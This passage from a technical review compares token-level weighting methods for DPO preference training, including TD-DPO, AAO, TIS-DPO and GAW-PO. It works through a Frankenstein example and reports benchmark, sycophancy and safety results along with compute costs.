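A program then finds the longest run of text that both responses contain, and repeats the search in the text on either side. Rejected tokens inside a shared run get a weight of 0.5, and all other rejected tokens get a weight of 2. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

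This works well in the original Frankenstein pair, where the penalty on "1831" doubles and the penalty on the birth sentence after it halves. But if the rejected response also contains the true sentence "Her mother was Mary Wollstonecraft.", which has no match in the chosen response, the penalty on that sentence doubles too. Text matching suits minimal-edit pairs, whose rejected responses contain little extra material. In ordinary pairs, it could make collateral suppression worse.

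The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Training | Answers without sycophancy, percent | Average tokens | Repeated four-token sequences, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.24 | 9.54 | 0.98 |
| DPO | 86.81 | 17.76 | 4.13 |
| TD-DPO (weights on the rejected side) | 92.31 | 7.75 | 0.33 |
| Same weights on both sides | 90.11 | 11.00 | 1.41 |
| Same weights on the chosen side | 80.77 | 17.16 | 5.28 |
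| Strict mask on shared tokens, both sides | 87.91 | 9.32 | 0.45 |

TD-DPO beat plain DPO by ten answers out of 182. The gain was nine to ten points for two other models, but the gap shrank to three answers when DeepSeek judged the Qwen answers. On separate multiple-choice questions where the user suggested a right or wrong answer, TD-DPO's accuracy was 73.5 percent and DPO's was 70.8 percent.

The developers also compared each trained model's token probabilities on the same reference answers with those of the SFT model. The probabilities of differing tokens had changed by about the same amount under DPO and TD-DPO, but those of shared tokens had changed more under DPO. DPO had also lowered the probability of stopping at the end of the reference answer, which fits its longer and more repetitive outputs. Under TD-DPO, that probability stayed close to the SFT model's.

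TD-DPO kept shared text more stable in these measurements, but a lighter penalty may not be the only reason. Because the weights apply only to the rejected response, a token in the shared opening has a net coefficient of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the loss also directly raises its probability. The end-of-response token gets a similar advantage if the matching counts it as shared. Weighting both responses equally removes this advantage, and in that run the shared tokens drifted further and repetition rose from 0.33 to 1.41 percent.

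The developers conclude from the strict mask's lower score that shared tokens anchor the training. But unlike TD-DPO, the mask also removes the upward push on shared tokens in the chosen response. A fairer comparison is with equal weights on both sides, which scored 90.11. The mask gave only four fewer correct answers than that, and its outputs were shorter and less repetitive.

Using minimal-edit pairs mattered about as much as weighting the tokens. When GPT-4.1 could rewrite freely, TD-DPO scored 87.91, only two more correct answers than plain DPO got with minimal-edit pairs.

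### Comparing embeddings

AAO matches tokens by meaning instead of spelling. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, compare each token's input embedding, the vector that represents it before the model takes any context into account, with those of all tokens in the other response. They keep the highest similarity and rescale it to a value $S$ between zero and one. The weight is

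$$w=\begin{cases}(1-S)^2 & \text{if } S>a\\ 1 & \text{if } b\le S\le a\\ 1+S & \text{if } S<b\end{cases}$$

A small network adjusts the thresholds $a$ and $b$ during training. The weights apply to both responses. An implementation should rescale the similarities over all pairs of tokens, as the paper's text describes, because the printed formula rescales for each token separately, which would give every token a similarity of one.

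A word that occurs anywhere in both responses has a similarity of one and therefore a weight of zero. In the Frankenstein pair, this removes the whole birth sentence from both responses' scores. If the embedding of the wrong date, "1831", has a similarity of 0.8 to that of "1818", and this is above the threshold, the wrong date has a weight of only 0.04. The name "Wollstonecraft" probably has no close match, so it would keep a weight of about one. AAO could then penalise a true name far more than the wrong date.

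The method also fails when a matching word is wrong in its context. Suppose the rejected response gives 1797 as the publication date. The chosen response contains 1797 as Shelley's birth year, so AAO gives the wrong date a weight of zero and the loss never directly corrects it. Dutulescu and colleagues point out the same problem in an arithmetic example, where a wrong "2" in the rejected response matches a correct "2" in the chosen one. TD-DPO handles the date better because it aligns the longest runs of text first, so the two publication dates line up.

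AAO nevertheless did well on chat benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, the Arena-Hard score was 41.0 with AAO, 26.0 with DPO and 25.4 with random weights. Training took only 0.4 percent longer than with DPO. Some of the gain may come from an extra loss that trains the threshold network, since that loss also rewards a higher likelihood for the chosen response. Li and colleagues tested chat quality and safety, not knowledge. When Dutulescu and colleagues ran AAO with fixed thresholds on other data, its average score on benchmarks with checkable answers was slightly lower than DPO's.

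### Contrasting two models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate each token's value from two models, one that leans towards good responses ($\pi^+$) and one that leans towards bad ones ($\pi^-$). The weight is

$$w=\exp\left(\mu\cdot\text{clamp}\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi^-(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right)$$

where the clamp cuts off values outside the stated range, and $\mu$ is 1 for chosen tokens and −1 for rejected ones. A rejected token's weight can therefore lie between 0.22 and 1.65. If the good model gives "1831" a probability of 0.1 and the bad model gives it 0.3, its weight is 1.65. If they give the true birth year 0.9 and 0.6, its weight in the rejected response is 0.67.

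They built the two models in three ways and trained Llama 2 7B on a safety dataset. With plain DPO, 74.4 percent of its responses were safe. With TIS-DPO, the share depended on the pair of models:

- 75.9 percent when one model received opposite prompts, such as an instruction to be harmless or harmful.
- 89.6 percent when SFT on chosen responses produced one model and SFT on rejected responses the other.
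- 96.7 percent when DPO produced one model and DPO with the responses swapped produced the other.

The most successful version of TIS-DPO has a weakness in how it weights factual content. Its good model comes from ordinary DPO, which penalises the Wollstonecraft sentence, and its bad model comes from reversed DPO, which rewards it. The good model may therefore give the sentence a lower probability than the bad one does, and TIS-DPO would then treat the sentence as low-value and increase its penalty. Any collateral suppression in the first run would carry over into the weights for the next.

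Setting all the weights to one gave 74.9 percent safe responses, so the estimated weights clearly mattered for safety. Random weights gave 21 percent, but that control is hard to interpret because the paper describes drawing them from the clamp's range of −0.5 to 1.5. A quarter of them would then be negative and push tokens in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues also report that the chosen reward rose under TIS-DPO and fell under DPO, but they applied the weights when computing the TIS-DPO reward, so the two curves don't measure the same thing.

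### Hidden states, confidence and sensitivity

*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang et al., 2025) describes OTPO, which gives more weight to tokens whose final-layer representations have a close counterpart in the other response. This is the opposite of TD-DPO's rule. OTPO would probably reduce the penalty on the Wollstonecraft sentence but keep a heavy one on "1831", which appears in the same context as "1818".

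*ConfPO* trains only on tokens whose probability is below the average for their response. These tokens include the moderately confident facts that are already most at risk. In the sycophancy data, the selected tokens matched the edited tokens only slightly better than a random selection of the same size.

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes TI-DPO, which weights each token by combining how strongly the model's final prediction depends on it with a preference for tokens in the middle of the response. Neither part of the weight depends on whether a rejected token is right or wrong.

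### Weights from gradients

GAW-PO (Dutulescu and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how much penalising each rejected token would harm the chosen response. It gives a token a smaller weight if the token's gradient $g_t$ has a positive dot product with the chosen response's gradient. GAW-PO computes the gradients themselves, whereas NTHR approximates a similar interaction from internal representations.

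Computing a gradient over all the parameters for every token would be too expensive. GAW-PO instead attaches a small adapter to the SFT model. The adapter covers the 64 strongest directions in each weight matrix and has about 160 million parameters. It serves only to measure gradients, and the later DPO run trains the full model. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute a combined gradient $g^+_{\text{pair}}$ for each chosen response.
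2. Average these over the whole dataset to get $g^+_{\text{global}}$.
3. For each rejected token, compute the dot product of its gradient with both directions and keep the larger one as the score $s_t$.
4. Turn the scores into weights.
5. Run DPO with these fixed weights on the rejected tokens and a weight of one on the chosen tokens.

In the first step, a plain sum of token gradients would mostly reflect the few tokens in the chosen response to which the model gave low probability. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore divide each token's gradient by $2(1-p)$, the size of its logit gradient, where $p$ is the token's probability. This multiplies the gradient of a token with a probability of 0.99 by 50, and that of a token at 0.4 by 0.83. High-probability tokens then count too, but the result is no longer the exact gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, so the score is only a rough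 estimate of the harm.

The weights are

$$s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t,g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t,g^+_{\text{global}}\rangle\big),\qquad w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A score of zero gives a weight of 0.5. Every rejected token, including the mistake, gets a lighter penalty than in plain DPO. The heaviest penalty in a response is at most 2.7 times the lightest.

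Forward-mode differentiation computes the dot products of one direction with the gradients of all the rejected tokens in a single pass, so the program never has to store those gradients. Even so, computing the weights for 209,000 pairs took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a full training run. The developers computed the weights once and reused them in every run.

### The weights on the Frankenstein pair

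The table compares the weights on the rejected Frankenstein response, including the Wollstonecraft sentence. The GAW-PO scores and the 0.8 similarity between the two dates for AAO are invented.

| Rejected text | DPO | TD-DPO | AAO | GAW-PO score, rescaled | GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary (first word) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 1831 | 1 | 2 | 0.04 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| London | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
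| 1797 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Wollstonecraft | 1 | 2 | about 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |

"London" gets a high GAW-PO score because the chosen response contains the same word in a similar context. Its penalty is less than half the penalty on the mistake, "1831". "Wollstonecraft" has no counterpart in the chosen response, so its score is likely to be near zero and its penalty about three quarters of the penalty on "1831".

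Only the dataset-wide direction could otherwise protect such a fact. It averages over 209,000 chosen responses, so it probably captures common habits of formatting and phrasing better than any one fact about a writer's mother. In the actual data, this direction set the score for only 21 percent of rejected tokens.

The real weights look sensible in selected examples. In a chemistry answer that called several oxides strongly basic, the word "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. In a task about drug combinations, correctly copied drug names had low weights, and the start of an invented combination had a high one. But there are only three of these examples, and Dutulescu and colleagues did not measure how often correct tokens get lower weights than mistakes.

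### The comparison on 11 benchmarks

They used each method to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model from its SFT checkpoint. Each score is an average over three runs. BBH tests reasoning, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| | SFT | DPO | TIS-DPO | TI-DPO | AAO | GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 39.86 | 41.02 | 41.34 | 40.91 | 40.52 | 41.99 |
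| BBH | 44.40 | 45.45 | 45.33 | 45.13 | 44.87 | 49.81 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.30 | 21.36 | 21.88 | 21.24 | 20.92 | 24.78 |
| MMLU | 66.75 | 66.91 | 67.70 | 67.63 | 67.09 | 67.92 |
| GPQA | 31.47 | 33.26 | 34.08 | 31.55 | 30.88 | 29.76 |

GAW-PO had the best average and the best score on eight benchmarks. BBH and LiveCodeBench together account for nearly three quarters of its lead over DPO. On the two benchmarks that depend most on knowledge, the MMLU score rose by one point, while the GPQA score fell 3.5 points below DPO's and 1.7 below the SFT model's.

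This comparison can't show that the weights caused the gain, because GAW-PO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and plain DPO used $2\times10^{-6}$. When Dutulescu and colleagues later trained both methods at $10^{-5}$, the two performed similarly at the larger values of $\beta$, including the 0.1 used in the table. Much of the one-point lead may therefore come from the learning rate.

The methods performed very differently when $\beta$ was small. Plain DPO did best at about 0.02, then got worse quickly as $\beta$ fell, losing almost all of its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and reached its highest average in this comparison, 47.82, at 0.002. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight on a pair's gradient falls to about half its initial value at a margin of 10, but with $\beta=0.002$ the same drop takes a margin of 500. The optimiser also rescales gradients, so a small $\beta$ does little to shrink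 the update steps. Plain DPO can therefore keep suppressing rejected responses long after the model has learned to distinguish the two responses in a pair.

### Better aim or a weaker penalty?

Two control runs at $\beta=0.002$ help explain the robustness. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of the GAW-PO weights. The other drew each weight at random between zero and one.

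| | GAW-PO | Uniform weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| BBH | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
| MMLU | 69.98 | 68.03 | 67.86 |
| GPQA | 35.04 | 34.75 | 34.82 |

Uniform weights prevented the collapse even though they don't depend on which content is correct. They are the same as DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.489, so most of GAW-PO's robustness is available without weighting tokens individually.

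Scaling down the whole margin also can't explain the improvement. Multiplying both sides by 0.489 would be roughly the same as halving $\beta$, and plain DPO got worse when $\beta$ fell below 0.02. The improvement came from the imbalance between the two sides, which makes training partly resemble SFT.

Choosing the weights by gradient added another 2.1 points on average. More than half of that gain comes from HumanEval+, and without that benchmark the advantage over uniform weights is 1.0 point. HumanEval+ scores were unusually sensitive in these experiments. With two directions instead of the single dataset-wide one, the score dropped to 63.01, close to the result for uniform weights, but with four and eight directions it was about 75.6.

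The weaker, one-sided penalty therefore explains most of the difference from plain DPO at low $\beta$, and better targeting explains a smaller part. The targeting may help by sparing correct content, by keeping more of the penalty on mistakes, or both. Two more runs could separate these effects. One would use the GAW-PO weights only on correct tokens and the other only on wrong tokens, with a weight of 0.489 everywhere else.

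The two-point advantage on MMLU is the best sign that the weights preserve knowledge, but scores on GPQA barely differ. None of the weighting papers tested whether models could still recall facts from the rejected responses. The closest evidence elsewhere comes from Yang and colleagues, who averaged results over three models. TI-DPO scored 62.0 on TruthfulQA and 70.0 on MMLU, compared with 56.7 and 65.3 for DPO. TIS-DPO did about as well, with 62.5 and 69.3.

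### When the cost is justified

A developer should try a uniform factor on the rejected side first, because it needs no extra computation and is the baseline that token weights have to beat. Text matching needs almost no extra computation and suits short pairs that differ by a small edit. Before using text matching, the developer should check how much true material appears only in the rejected responses, because TD-DPO's weights would double the penalty on it.

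GAW-PO is easiest to justify for a team that plans many runs on the same pairs and the same SFT checkpoint. A new checkpoint needs new weights, because the gradients depend on the model. The 63 GPU-hours raise the total for a single run from 40 GPU-hours to 103, but spread over ten runs they add about 16 percent to the training compute. The best version of TIS-DPO would add more on the same model, about 80 GPU-hours, because it needs two extra DPO runs.

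Gradient weights can distinguish correct content from the mistake when the preferred and rejected responses share much of their content, as programs and structured records often do. For facts found only in rejected responses, Mask-DPO's sentence labels remain the more direct remedy.

A small trial can show whether the weights suit a dataset. At the rate Dutulescu and colleagues report, scoring 1,000 pairs takes about 20 GPU-minutes, with the average direction computed from the same sample. A person can then mark correct and incorrect passages in a few hundred of the rejected responses. If true statements that have no equivalent in the chosen response get almost the same average weight as the mistakes, GAW-PO will protect those statements little better than a uniform factor would.
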